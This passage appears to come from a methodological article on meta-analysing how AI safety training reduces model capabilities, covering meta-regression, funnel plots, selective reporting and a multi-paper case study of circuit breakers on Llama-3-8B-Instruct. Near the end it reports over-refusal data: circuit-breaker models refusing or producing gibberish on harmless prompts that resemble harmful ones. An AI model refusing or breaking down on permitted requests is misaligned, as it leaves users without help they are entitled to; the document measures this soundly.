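$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_A \bar{x}_j + \beta_W (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j) + u_j + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The coefficient $\beta_A$ describes differences between papers, and $\beta_W$ describes differences within them. In the model-size example, $\beta_A$ would be negative and $\beta_W$ positive. A developer who wants to know how size affects the loss from a given method needs $\beta_W$.

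### Few papers, many moderators and missing settings

The usual advice is to have at least ten studies for each moderator in a regression, so the eight moderators listed above would need at least 80 studies. Even that would be too few in practice, because a moderator with several categories needs several coefficients. For example, if the studies used six inference engines, that moderator would need five coefficients. Some categories may also contain hardly any studies. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of persuasion by language models, could not pool results for four of the models because each appeared in fewer than two studies.

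Testing moderators one at a time makes the regressions possible but creates more chances for a false positive. If eight independent moderators have no effect, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. In Harbord and Higgins's example of ten trials of exercise as a treatment for depression, a regression with five moderators appeared to explain 100% of the variance between trials, with only four degrees of freedom left. One moderator, whether the trial was published only as an abstract, had a p-value of 0.023 on its own but 0.089 after a permutation test that allowed for all five.

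*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of collaboration between people and AI, used a separate regression for each moderator without such a correction. It therefore treated the differences as descriptive, which is reasonable for a first look at the data. It also left out results when the source paper didn't give enough information to code the moderator.

Leaving out results with missing settings could remove most of the data on capability loss. If papers report each of three settings half the time, independently of one another, only about one paper in eight will report all three, so 80 papers would shrink to about ten. The remaining papers may be unusual, since teams that document their settings might also be more careful about parsing and output limits. Coding missing settings as "unknown" keeps the incomplete results in the analysis, but the coefficient for that category has no clear meaning.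 Asking the researchers for the missing settings is better where they still have them.

Even a careful meta-regression may predict new results poorly if important moderators are missing. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) used earlier research to predict the results of large replication projects. One of these, ManyBabies 4, repeated an infant psychology experiment in many laboratories. Meta-regression with a correction for publication bias hardly improved the prediction for that project. The paper notes that studies often don't measure or report many of the moderators that could matter.

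### A meta-regression of software agents

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, applied these methods to AI agents that fix software bugs. They asked whether a finding from one setup holds in others, though they did not study capability loss. They used 64,380 runs from 126 configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. Each configuration combines a language model with a framework, the program that supplies the model's tools and workflow. The team treated each configuration as a study.

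For each configuration, they measured how a feature of the agent's behaviour related to success. They paired every solved run with every unsolved one. The measure, $r$, is the share of pairs in which the solved run had the lower value of the feature, minus the share in which it had the higher value. They pooled $r$ across the 119 configurations with enough solved and unsolved runs. The last two columns of the table give the share of variance that each moderator explained.

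| Feature | Pooled $r$ | Positive, negative | $I^2$ | Framework | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | +0.32 | 111, 4 | 91% | 64% | 10% |
| Error rate | +0.01 | 47, 48 | 69% | 36% | 26% |
| Share of activity just after an error | −0.02 | 37, 63 | 73% | 39% | 27% |

Runs with fewer turns succeeded more often in nearly every configuration, although the strength of the relationship varied. A low error rate went with success in 47 configurations and with failure in 48. Yet $I^2$ was higher for the number of turns than for the error rate. A high $I^2$ among capability changes could likewise mean losses of different sizes, such as one, three and five points, or a mixture of losses and gains. Only the first would support a general warning about a method.

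If error rate had no effect in any configuration, chance alone would produce about as many positive values as negative ones, so an even split in sign does not prove a real conflict. The $I^2$ of 69% makes chance alone an unlikely explanation here.

Ma and colleagues tested framework and model family in separate regressions because 119 configurations were too few to estimate the effects of 43 frameworks and six families together. To see how much variance 43 categories would explain by chance, they shuffled the framework labels 2,000 times. Random labels explained 33% of the variance on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of twenty. The real labels exceeded 45% for seven of 13 features, including the number of turns, but not for error rate. The same check would be useful for *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, which applied meta-regression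 to only 20 studies.

The shuffling also shows that comparing 64% with 10% exaggerates the framework's importance, because 43 framework labels can fit far more noise than six labels can. For activity just after an error, framework explained more than model family did, but only model family explained more than expected by chance.

Frameworks and models were also confounded, because 36 of the 44 frameworks appeared with only one model family. Ma and colleagues therefore held one fixed at a time, examining three language models in six to eight frameworks each and 33 models in a single framework. For a fixed model, the framework explained 17% to 90% of the variation in what the agents did, such as how often they ran tests. This is strong evidence that frameworks change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they change which behaviour leads to success. The matching experiment for capability loss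 would test one model in several setups, before and after safety training.

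## Funnel plots and selective reporting of small losses

Meta-regression can explain differences only among published results. If researchers tend to leave out large capability losses, the pooled loss will be too small, however carefully the analyst models the evaluation setup. Analysts usually look for such gaps with a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its standard error.

### Reading a funnel plot

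*Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard funnel plot. The horizontal axis shows the effect, here the capability change $d$, so losses are on the left. The vertical axis shows the standard error, with zero at the top. Chance scatters the imprecise results at the bottom more widely than the precise ones at the top, so the plot looks like an upside-down funnel. Analysts often add a triangle that extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the common-effect average. If all studies have the same true effect and none are missing, about 95% of the points should fall inside the triangle.

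Three of the six invented studies pooled earlier fall outside the triangle. This reflects the heterogeneity already found and doesn't show that any results are missing. Heterogeneity widens a funnel, but makes it lopsided only if the true effects are related to study size.

An analyst would expect the lower left corner of a funnel plot to be empty if small studies with large losses had gone unreported. Judging this by eye is unreliable, and Sterne and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers were poor at identifying publication bias from funnel plots.

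### Three statistical tools

Egger's regression tests for asymmetry by fitting a line through the plot:

$$d_i = a + b\,\text{SE}_i + e_i$$

The regression weights each study by $1/\text{SE}_i^2$. In a symmetric funnel, $b$ is close to zero. The intercept $a$ is the predicted result of a study with no chance error, and some analysts use it as an average corrected for selective reporting. Haghnejad and Farahati note that $a$ tends to underestimate a nonzero true effect, so the method they describe replaces the standard error with its square whenever $a$ differs significantly from zero.

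The correction assumes that selection weakens as studies become more precise, so that the most precise studies are almost unbiased. It also needs many studies. For the six invented studies, $b$ is −2.4 with a standard error of 3.5 (p ≈ 0.5), and $a$ is +0.2, so the correction would turn an average loss of 0.8 points into a small gain. Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, and say that substantial heterogeneity can raise the minimum well above ten.

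Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing and adds substitutes for them. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a review that uses the method, describes a repeated cycle of trimming, filling and recalculating. Suppose the pooled $d$ is −0.5 and one small study found +0.9, with no counterpart on the other side. Without that study, the average is −0.7. The method then restores the study and adds an imaginary one equally far below −0.7, at −2.3, so the final average is still −0.7.

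This assumes that the complete set of studies would be symmetric and that the missing ones are the most extreme on one side. *Do Intervention Programs in Child Care Promote the Quality of Caregiver-Child Interactions?* gives the usual justification, which is that small studies without significant results are less likely to be published.

Selection models describe the filter directly. If $f(d)$ is the distribution of all results and $w(p)$ is the relative chance that a result with p-value $p$ gets published, the published results follow

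$$f_{\text{pub}}(d) \propto w(p)\, f(d)$$

The analyst chooses a form for $w$, such as one constant for significant results and another for the rest, and estimates it together with the average effect. The resulting estimate depends on that choice and on the assumed distribution of true effects. Haghnejad and Farahati report that one large simulation study recommended using these models to explore different degrees of bias rather than to produce a single corrected figure.

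### Who gains from a small loss

These tools come from fields where researchers usually hope to find an effect. A team that proposes a safety method hopes to find a significant improvement in safety but no significant change in capability.

Some standard advice on funnel plots reverses when authors prefer to report small losses. Analysts can shade a funnel plot to show which results would be statistically significant. According to Sterne and colleagues, gaps in the non-significant region suggest reporting bias, while gaps among highly significant results suggest another cause. For capability loss, authors who want a small result would leave a gap among the significant losses. Sterne and colleagues also say that an analyst can probably rule out publication bias if no study has a significant result, but a literature without significant capability losses could equally result from selective reporting.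 Methods such as the p-curve, which use only significant p-values, would discard the non-significant results that authors are most eager to report.

Selection can also favor large losses. A team with a new method usually tests older methods for comparison, and its own method looks better if the older ones reduce capability more. The team may overstate those losses without being dishonest, for example by spending months adjusting its own method and an afternoon on the older ones.

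The published losses collected earlier partly fit this pattern. For example, Xie and colleagues found a much larger loss for ordinary refusal training than for their own version. But the new methods may really be better, and some teams do publish unflattering results about their own work, as Yin and colleagues did for their margin calibration step.

### Evidence from machine learning

Nobody seems to have measured how selectively researchers report capability losses. The closest evidence is a review of a different part of machine learning, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024). McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard numerical method for solving the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning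 beat the standard method and four reported that it did worse.

McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 winning papers used a weak baseline. Many had compared a fast but rough machine-learning solver with a slow, highly accurate standard one, although the standard solver would also run faster at lower accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven.

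A similar mistake is possible in safety research. A new method can appear to reduce capability less than an older one because it leaves the model less safe. A fair comparison would adjust the strength of one method until both models are equally safe, just as McGreivy and Hakim require solvers to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time.

They also looked for results that papers had left out. Physics-informed neural networks, another way to solve these equations, are widely known to be slower than standard methods. In a random sample of 60 papers on them, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract and 12% anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods, 80% put the comparison in the abstract. Some of the 60 teams may have left out speed because they were studying something else, and McGreivy and Hakim accept that factors other than bias could contribute.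 Still, a gap this large suggests that a missing capability benchmark in a safety paper is weak evidence that the score held up.

In psychology, some journals have removed the incentive to report selectively by offering Registered Reports, a format in which they commit to publishing a study whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so selective reporting may not explain the whole difference.

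### Missing studies, missing benchmarks and tuned settings

Large losses can go unreported, for example when a team abandons a method that ruins the model and never writes a paper about it. Medical reviewers can sometimes find unpublished studies in trial registries, but safety research has no comparable registry. Whether a team publishes may depend more on the safety results than on capability, since safety is usually the paper's main claim.

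A team may also publish the study but omit the benchmarks with the worst scores. Sterne and colleagues point out that a report of a medical trial can't easily leave out deaths, because readers expect to see them. Readers of safety papers similarly expect MMLU but might not notice a missing programming test. MMLU is also one of the benchmarks least sensitive to some kinds of damage, so the hardest score to omit may often show the smallest loss. If the team has released the model, however, anyone can run the missing test, which is rarely possible with a finished medical trial.

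*ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for assessing the risk of bias from missing evidence. According to the paper, earlier methods help reviewers judge whether studies or results are missing, but not how much the omissions affect the meta-analysis.

The third possibility leaves no gap at all. A team may adjust the prompt, output limit or stopping point, or repeat the training, until the measured loss looks acceptable. Suppose that the true loss is 1.0 point, that measured losses follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 0.6, and that teams report only runs with a measured loss of at most 1.0. They then report the lower half of the distribution, whose average is

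$$1.0 - 0.6 \times \frac{\phi(0)}{\Phi(0)} = 1.0 - 0.6 \times \frac{0.399}{0.5} = 0.52$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. The literature would show about half the true loss. If every attempt is independent, a team needs only two attempts on average to get a reportable result. Every team can therefore publish, and trim-and-fill would be trying to replace studies that were never missing.

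Repeated attempts on one benchmark use the same questions, so a team can exploit only the random error that varies between runs. But some settings, such as a low output limit, can systematically reduce the measured loss, so choosing one could lower the reported loss by more than luck would.

Selection of this kind also makes results agree too well. The reported losses in the example have a standard deviation of 0.36 points, although chance error alone should produce 0.6. A $Q$ far below its degrees of freedom is therefore a warning sign of selection, but not proof, because using the formula for independent scores overestimates the standard errors and produces the same pattern.

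### Why the rule for reporting matters

Whether Egger's regression can undo the bias depends on the teams' reporting rule. The next table compares the rule above with one where teams report a loss only if it is not statistically significant, meaning smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The true loss is still 1.0 point.

| SE | Share reported, loss at most 1.0 | Average reported loss | Share reported, loss not significant | Average reported loss |
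|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.76 | 8% | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.52 | 62% | 0.63 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 0.04 | 87% | 0.71 |

With the fixed cutoff, imprecise studies have the largest bias, as Egger's method assumes. The averages lie exactly on the line $d = -1.0 + 0.80\,\text{SE}$, so the intercept recovers the true loss. Half of all results are missing here, but a guideline that Haghnejad and Farahati cite classifies any slope below 1 as "little to modest" selection.

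With the significance rule, the most precise studies have the largest bias. When the standard error is 0.3, a true loss of one point is usually significant, so only studies that happen to measure an unusually small loss are published. If the three study sizes contribute equal numbers of published studies, the weighted average loss is 0.50 points. Correcting with Egger's intercept gives 0.35, which is even further from the true loss.

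A selection model could correct for the significance rule if the analyst lets significant losses have a lower chance of publication. Suppose the true loss is 1.0 points, and teams report every non-significant loss but only a quarter of the significant ones. At a standard error of 0.6, the average published loss would be 0.76 points, and a model with the right publication rates could recover the true loss. If teams publish no significant losses, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

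Selection in both directions is even harder to detect. Suppose that the true loss is 1.0, a method's authors report only losses up to that size, rival teams report only larger ones, and the two groups publish equally often. With a standard error of 0.6, the authors' average is 0.52 and the rivals' is 1.48. Their combined results form a complete normal distribution around the true loss, so the funnel is symmetric. The pooled average is correct, but only because the two biases cancel. Marking each point by who ran the test would reveal the split, but it wouldn't show which group, if either, was closer to the true loss.

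If both groups published only striking results, the funnel would instead be hollow. Haghnejad and Farahati describe this pattern in contested areas of economics, where a significant result in either direction is publishable. The average may then have little bias, but the published results will seem to disagree more than the full set of results would.

### Asymmetry without selection

A funnel plot can also be asymmetric when every team reports all its results. Sterne and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of studies, each with a different true effect and a symmetric funnel. Combining the groups in one plot produces strong asymmetry (p < 0.001 on Egger's test).

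Benchmarks can form such groups because those with fewer questions have larger standard errors. A result's height on the plot therefore depends partly on its benchmark, with MMLU results at the top and GPQA results near the bottom.

Suppose an intervention lowers scores by 0.5 points on MMLU, 2 on GSM8K and 4 on GPQA, and the same number of studies use each benchmark. With standard errors of 0.32, 1.03 and 2.66 points, as at a flip rate of 14%, Egger's regression would give an intercept of almost exactly zero and a slope of about −1.7, which counts as "substantial" selection under the guideline if it is significant. An analyst who trusted the correction would conclude that the intervention does not lower scores, although it lowers all three and no results are missing.

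The flip rate causes asymmetry even within one benchmark, because the paired standard error grows with it. On GSM8K, an intervention with a 4% flip rate has a standard error of 0.55 points, and one with a 25% flip rate has a standard error of 1.4 points. The loss can't exceed the flip rate, so the first intervention can lower accuracy by at most 4 points and the second by at most 25. Interventions that change more answers will therefore tend to have both larger standard errors and larger losses.

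Medical statisticians have a similar problem with odds ratios, whose standard errors are mathematically linked to the size of the effect. Sterne and colleagues recommend tests that avoid this link, but those tests require counts for two separate groups of patients, so they can't be applied directly to paired answers from two models.

Both of these effects place large losses at the bottom of the plot, while teams that apply a fixed cutoff remove large losses from there. These can cancel out, leaving a symmetric funnel despite heavy selection.

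### Better plots for benchmark results

Using a separate funnel plot for each benchmark prevents differences between benchmarks from creating asymmetry. Replacing the standard error with a measure of sample size, such as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ questions, removes the influence of the flip rate. But with both changes, every study that used the full benchmark has the same $N$, so their points form a horizontal line, and only studies that tested a subset of the questions appear elsewhere. Sterne and colleagues advise against asymmetry tests when studies have similar standard errors, and the same reasoning applies to similar sample sizes.

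For a single benchmark, plotting the losses on one line, labeled by who ran each test, may be more useful than a funnel plot. Many losses just below a round number such as one point, with very few just above it, would suggest a cutoff. Detecting this pattern would take many more results than most safety methods have.

With many papers and several benchmarks, an analyst can extend Egger's regression. Haghnejad and Farahati show how to add features that may change the true effect and features that may change the selection. For capability loss, one version is

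$$d_i = a_{k(i)} + \frac{b + g R_i}{\sqrt{N_i}} + e_i$$

Here $a_{k(i)}$ is a separate intercept for the benchmark that study $i$ used, and $R_i$ is 1 if a rival team ran the test and 0 if the method's authors did. The slope is $b$ for authors and $b + g$ for rivals, so the two groups can have opposite biases. The model still can't detect a bias that is the same at every sample size. It also requires studies within each benchmark that used different numbers of questions.

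A random-effects average gives small studies more weight than a common-effect average does, so it can increase the influence of selective reporting among them. Sterne and colleagues describe trials of magnesium after heart attacks, where one very large trial found no benefit. That trial received 90% of the weight in a common-effect analysis, which also found no benefit. In a random-effects analysis, the small trials dominated and magnesium seemed to work. A later trial found no effect. Sterne and colleagues recommend comparing the two averages whenever a funnel plot is asymmetric and the studies are heterogeneous.

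### How the tests behaved in two AI meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Egger's regression found clear asymmetry in the comparison with people alone (slope 1.96, p = 0.002) but not in the stricter comparison (slope −0.67, p = 0.44). A rank correlation test gave the same results. Both comparisons used the same experiments, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that selection affects the comparison with people alone more because researchers and journals are mainly interested in whether AI helps people. Some of the asymmetry could also be an artefact, because they measured effects in standard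 deviations, and the standard error of such an effect grows with its size.

They did not correct the averages, partly because correction methods can overshoot. They also argue that selection is unlikely to explain the poor average result in the stricter comparison, since researchers would presumably prefer to publish successes. Similarly, if a method's own authors report a large capability loss, selection in their favour can't explain it.

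*AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' self-updating successor, had much more data by October 2026, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Egger's test again found asymmetry in the comparison with people alone (p < 0.001), with larger effects in smaller experiments. But trim-and-fill added no studies, so the corrected average was the same as the original. For the stricter comparison, trim-and-fill also added no studies, and Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.098). That comparison had only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the other, so the test was less likely to detect asymmetry.

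The two tools can disagree because one looks for a slope across the whole plot, while trim-and-fill looks for unmatched studies at one edge. True differences between the experiments also accounted for about 93% of the variation in their results. With so much scatter on both sides, trim-and-fill may find a counterpart for nearly every extreme result. *AutoAnalysis* warns that even if trim-and-fill adds no studies, that can't fully settle the concern about small experiments.

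Even when several methods detect bias, they may disagree about its size. *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (Hozova, Havranek and Irsova, 2026) pooled 533 estimates of how the share of women on a company's board affects its environmental and social rating. The average was 0.28 rating points for each percentage point of women, and different corrections lowered it to between 0.08 and 0.17. When the most extreme values were left unadjusted, Egger's slope was no longer significant in some analyses, and the corrected average rose to between 0.25 and 0.31. The paper therefore based its conclusion on the methods that gave similar answers with and without the adjustment.

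## One method measured by several groups: circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Circuit breakers are a good test case for these methods because several teams have measured how the intervention affects the same model's capabilities. At least four papers report scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, with and without circuit breakers. Their results roughly agree on multiple-choice accuracy, but range from a small loss to a large, suspicious gain on a benchmark scored by another model.

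### The method and the first estimate

Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations change direction when it starts to produce harmful text, which often turns the rest of the reply into gibberish. The training uses harmful examples $x_s$ and ordinary conversations $x_r$. If $h$ is the original model's activations and $h'$ the trained model's, the loss is

$$c_s \max\left(0, \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\right) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert$$

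The first term pushes the activations on harmful text towards a right angle with the original ones, and the second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its starting value while $c_r$ rises from zero to that same value.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced the method and gave the first estimate of how much it reduces capability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8%. MMLU fell from 65.6% to 65.0%, and GSM8K fell from 78.6% to 78.5%, a difference of about one GSM8K question. Average accuracy across six benchmarks fell by 0.4 points.

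The paper describes the loss as less than 1%, which is true of the averages, but the HellaSwag score fell by 1.8 points, from 78.6% to 76.8%. That loss is probably real, because HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions and the standard error would be only 0.5 points even at a flip rate of 24%.

Zou and colleagues also report a model called Cygnet, which scored higher than the original on average. It combines circuit breakers with other changes to the model's representations, so its gain does not measure the effect of circuit breakers alone.

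### Accuracy in four papers

The other three papers propose rival defences and use circuit breakers as a baseline. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested the released checkpoint, the copy of the trained weights that Zou and colleagues published. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trained its own circuit-breaker model for its accuracy tests. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested both a released and a retrained version.

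| Study | Checkpoint | Benchmark | Before → after | $d$ | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Original | MMLU | 65.6 → 65.0 | −0.6 | Open LLM Leaderboard tasks |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Released | MMLU | 68.1 → 67.6 | −0.5 | lighteval harness, five examples, at most 100 questions per subject |
| Wertheizer and colleagues | Retrained | MMLU | 66.7 → 65.1 | −1.6 | Five examples |
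| Zou and colleagues | Original | GSM8K | 78.6 → 78.5 | −0.1 | Open LLM Leaderboard tasks |
| Yousefpour and colleagues | Released | Average of eight | 67.1 → 66.5 | −0.7 | Includes one benchmark scored by a judge |
| Yousefpour and colleagues | Retrained | Average of eight | 67.1 → 66.6 | −0.6 | As above |

The first two rows are the closest to a clean replication here, assuming that Zou and colleagues released the same weights they tested. The undefended model scored 2.5 points higher in Muhamed and colleagues' setup, but the measured loss differed by only 0.1 points, which is within rounding error. The setup therefore had a large effect on both models' scores but almost none on the difference between them. Borrowing a baseline from the other paper would have given misleading results. Comparing Muhamed and colleagues' circuit-breaker score with Zou and colleagues' undefended score gives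 a gain of 2.0 points, while comparing Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker score with Muhamed and colleagues' undefended score gives a loss of 3.1.

It is less certain that the loss differs from zero. At a flip rate of 14%, the standard error is 0.32 points on the full MMLU and 0.50 on the 5,700 questions that Muhamed and colleagues' cap allows, so neither loss reaches two standard errors. The true flip rate may be lower, since the training is designed to keep ordinary activations unchanged. At 5%, Zou and colleagues' loss would be about three standard errors from zero. Muhamed and colleagues' test can't add much evidence, because it uses the same weights and presumably a subset of the same questions.

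The retrained model in *AnchorRep* lost a full point more. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.45 points at the same flip rate of 14%, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it, but differences in training might. Wertheizer and colleagues say they used the official recipe, but they list layers 18 to 30 as the training target, whereas Zou and colleagues targeted layers 10 and 20. Wertheizer and colleagues also took their harmful examples from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, while Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write theirs.

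When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of the ordinary conversations, average attack success fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but capability also fell. The extra point of MMLU loss could therefore come from the layers, the data, the random seed or an interaction with the evaluation setup, and we cannot tell which from the table. Yousefpour and colleagues also retrained with different data, but the average capability scores of their released and retrained versions differed by only 0.1 points. The two versions were also about equally safe, with attacks succeeding 8.0% of the time against the released version and 8.6% against the retrained one.

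Two of the three papers show little sign that rival teams exaggerated the capability loss from circuit breakers. Muhamed and colleagues report that their own defence lost 1.3 points on MMLU, more than circuit breakers did. Yousefpour and colleagues' own method lowered their average score by 1.2 points, about twice as much as either version of circuit breakers.

### A gain on MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. A judge model scores every reply from 1 to 10. The benchmark tests longer answers than MMLU does, but its scores depend on the choice of judge model. In this table, $d$ is in points on the ten-point scale.

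| Study | Checkpoint | Before → after | $d$ | Judge and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Original | 8.05 → 8.00 | −0.05 | Not specified |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Released | 7.89 → 7.73 | −0.16 | GPT-4; most likely token, 512-token limit |
| Wertheizer and colleagues | Released | 6.44 → 7.20 | +0.76 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; most likely token, 512-token limit, 32-bit precision |
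| Wertheizer and colleagues | Retrained | 6.44 → 6.24 | −0.20 | As above |

(Wertheizer and colleagues give the last change as −0.18, which matches the baseline of 6.42 in their main tests.)

A gain of 0.76 would be remarkable for a method designed only to block harmful output. *AnchorRep* reports the gain in an appendix, which says that the team did not investigate the cause but then gives a fairly detailed explanation. The undefended model's files set the stop token to the end-of-turn token, which closes each chat message, while the released circuit-breaker checkpoint's files set it to the token that marks the end of a whole text.

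In 120 of its 160 replies, the released model continued past its answer into further turns of an invented conversation. Neither the undefended model nor the retrained one ever did this. The released model's first replies were 58% longer on average than the undefended model's, and 140 of its 160 replies reached the token limit, compared with 36 for the undefended model. On one programming question, the two models wrote the same code, but the undefended model scored 5 out of 10 and the released model, which added several turns agreeing with its own answer, scored 9.

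Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, so this explanation is plausible. Wertheizer and colleagues expect that the score would drop to the baseline or below without the extra turns, but they didn't test this. Cutting each saved reply at the first extra turn and judging it again would settle the question with little extra work.

The changes by category fit the explanation only partly:

| Category | Released, $d$ | Retrained, $d$ |
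|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.70 | −0.20 |
| Writing | +1.50 | +0.05 |
| Reasoning | +1.35 | −0.10 |
| Coding | +1.30 | +0.35 |
| Extracting information | +0.95 | −0.15 |
| Science and technology | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Role-play | +0.10 | −1.50 |
| Humanities | −1.25 | −0.15 |

If the judge rewarded only length, humanities scores should have risen too. The paper suggests that imaginary turns look like thoroughness to the judge in mathematics or coding but dilute an essay. That could be right, but the explanation was proposed after the scores were known.

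Role-play accounts for nearly all of the retrained model's loss. The average change over the other seven categories is −0.01. Wertheizer and colleagues think safety training made the model less willing to play a character. A few broken replies could also produce this loss. Each category has only 20 replies, so five replies whose scores dropped from 7 to 1 would lower the category's average by 1.5.

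The eight category changes also give a rough estimate of the chance error. Treating them as a random sample gives a standard error of 0.20 for the retrained model's average, so its loss of 0.20 is compatible with no loss or with a loss of half a point. If the other papers' errors are similar, their losses of 0.05 and 0.16 can't be distinguished from that loss or from zero.

The same calculation gives 0.35 for the released model, so its gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be. The weights alone can't explain the gain, because Muhamed and colleagues tested the same checkpoint with the same decoding rule and token limit and found a small loss. Lenient scoring can't explain it either, because the same judge scored the retrained model below the undefended one. The gain seems to require both this checkpoint and this setup, which makes it an interaction in the sense defined earlier.

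It is unclear which part of the setup matters. GPT-4 may not have rewarded the padding that raised the smaller judge's scores. Or FastChat, the program that Muhamed and colleagues used to run MT-Bench, may have stopped each reply at the end-of-turn token, so the replies GPT-4 scored had no padding. Scoring the same saved replies with both judges, with and without the extra turns, would distinguish between these explanations.

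It is also unclear whether the model itself has a fault. Wertheizer and colleagues suspect that the original training code used the wrong stop token, so the model never learned to end its turn. Alternatively, the model may have produced the correct end-of-turn token, and the evaluation software may have ignored it because the checkpoint's files named a different one. No one can tell from the saved text which happened, because the team removed special tokens when converting the output to text. If the first explanation is right, circuit-breaker training damaged a basic ability of a chat model, whereas changing one setting would fix the problem if the second is.

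Yousefpour and colleagues' average can be used to check the 0.76-point MT-Bench gain indirectly, because one of its eight components is the MT-Bench score multiplied by ten. A gain of 0.76 would have raised that component by 7.6 points. For the overall average to fall by 0.67, the other seven benchmarks would have had to lose an average of 1.9 points. That is much more than Zou and colleagues found on most of the same benchmarks, so the released checkpoint probably had no such gain in this test.

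However, the average may hide a different loss. Six of its eight components also appear in Zou and colleagues' results. If those six changed by the same amounts in both papers, the other two, HumanEval and a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH, must have lost about 2.2 points each. A loss of that size on HumanEval is fewer than four problems, which could easily be chance.

Wertheizer and colleagues used the retrained version in their main comparison. This was reasonable given the runaway replies, but it also makes their own defence look better. *AnchorRep* raised the MT-Bench score by 0.11, while the retrained version lowered it and the released version raised it by much more.

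### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The losses so far are small, but they appear much larger on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where circuit breakers are most likely to trigger by mistake.

| Study | Checkpoint | Prompts | Measure | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Original | WildChat, 500 real user requests | Refused | 2.2% → 6.2% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Released | XSTest | Complied | 94.8% → 95.6% |
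| Yousefpour and colleagues | Released | XSTest | Complied | 85.1% → 85.8% |
| Yousefpour and colleagues | Released | WildJailbreak, harmless part | Complied | 92.0% → 52.4% |
| Yousefpour and colleagues | Retrained | WildJailbreak, harmless part | Complied | 92.0% → 89.2% |
| Wertheizer and colleagues | Retrained | OR-Bench Hard, 1,320 prompts | Refused | 66.0% → 17.4% |
| Wertheizer and colleagues | Retrained | OR-Bench Hard, 1,320 prompts | Gibberish | 0% → 77.1% |

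On XSTest, the released checkpoint handled such prompts as well as the undefended model. But Zou and colleagues had included XSTest among the ordinary conversations that the training was meant to preserve, so the model had already been trained on this test. On WildJailbreak, which they do not list among their training data, the released checkpoint answered only about half of the harmless prompts. The retrained version did far better there, but its training data included samples from WildJailbreak.

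Refusals on OR-Bench fell by almost 49 points because most of the replies had become gibberish, which contains no phrase such as "I cannot". A refusal count alone would therefore make the model look much more helpful. Zou and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so when they counted refusals by models with circuit breakers, they also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, to detect broken replies.

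The 77% overstates what a user would lose, because the undefended model answered only about 34% of these prompts and refused the rest. The retrained model can have answered at most 23%, a drop of at least about 11 points. That is still far larger than the 1.6-point change on MMLU, and a reader couldn't detect it from either the MMLU score or the MT-Bench average. The paper doesn't give a gibberish rate for the released checkpoint, so the problem could be specific to this retraining.

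### Why these results do not support a pooled estimate

The tables contain three results for MMLU, four for MT-Bench and one for GSM8K. An average of the three MMLU results would do little to predict the result of the next attempt to train circuit breakers. With three studies, the older formula for a prediction interval uses a $t$ value of 12.7, so the interval would be too wide to be useful.

Yousefpour and colleagues' appendix breaks their averages down by benchmark, which would bring the number of MMLU results to five. Three of those would describe the released checkpoint, so the five results would cover only three training runs. More measurements of the released checkpoint could make the estimate of its capability loss very precise, but they would not show how much a second run of the same recipe would lose.

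The published scores also come without flip rates, so an analyst could not weight them properly. Wertheizer and colleagues don't say in their description of the benchmark how many MMLU questions they used. MT-Bench points from GPT-4 and from an 8-billion-parameter judge are also different units. The undefended model's score dropped from 7.89 to 6.44 between those two setups, and nobody knows whether a loss of 0.2 on one scale would also be 0.2 on the other.

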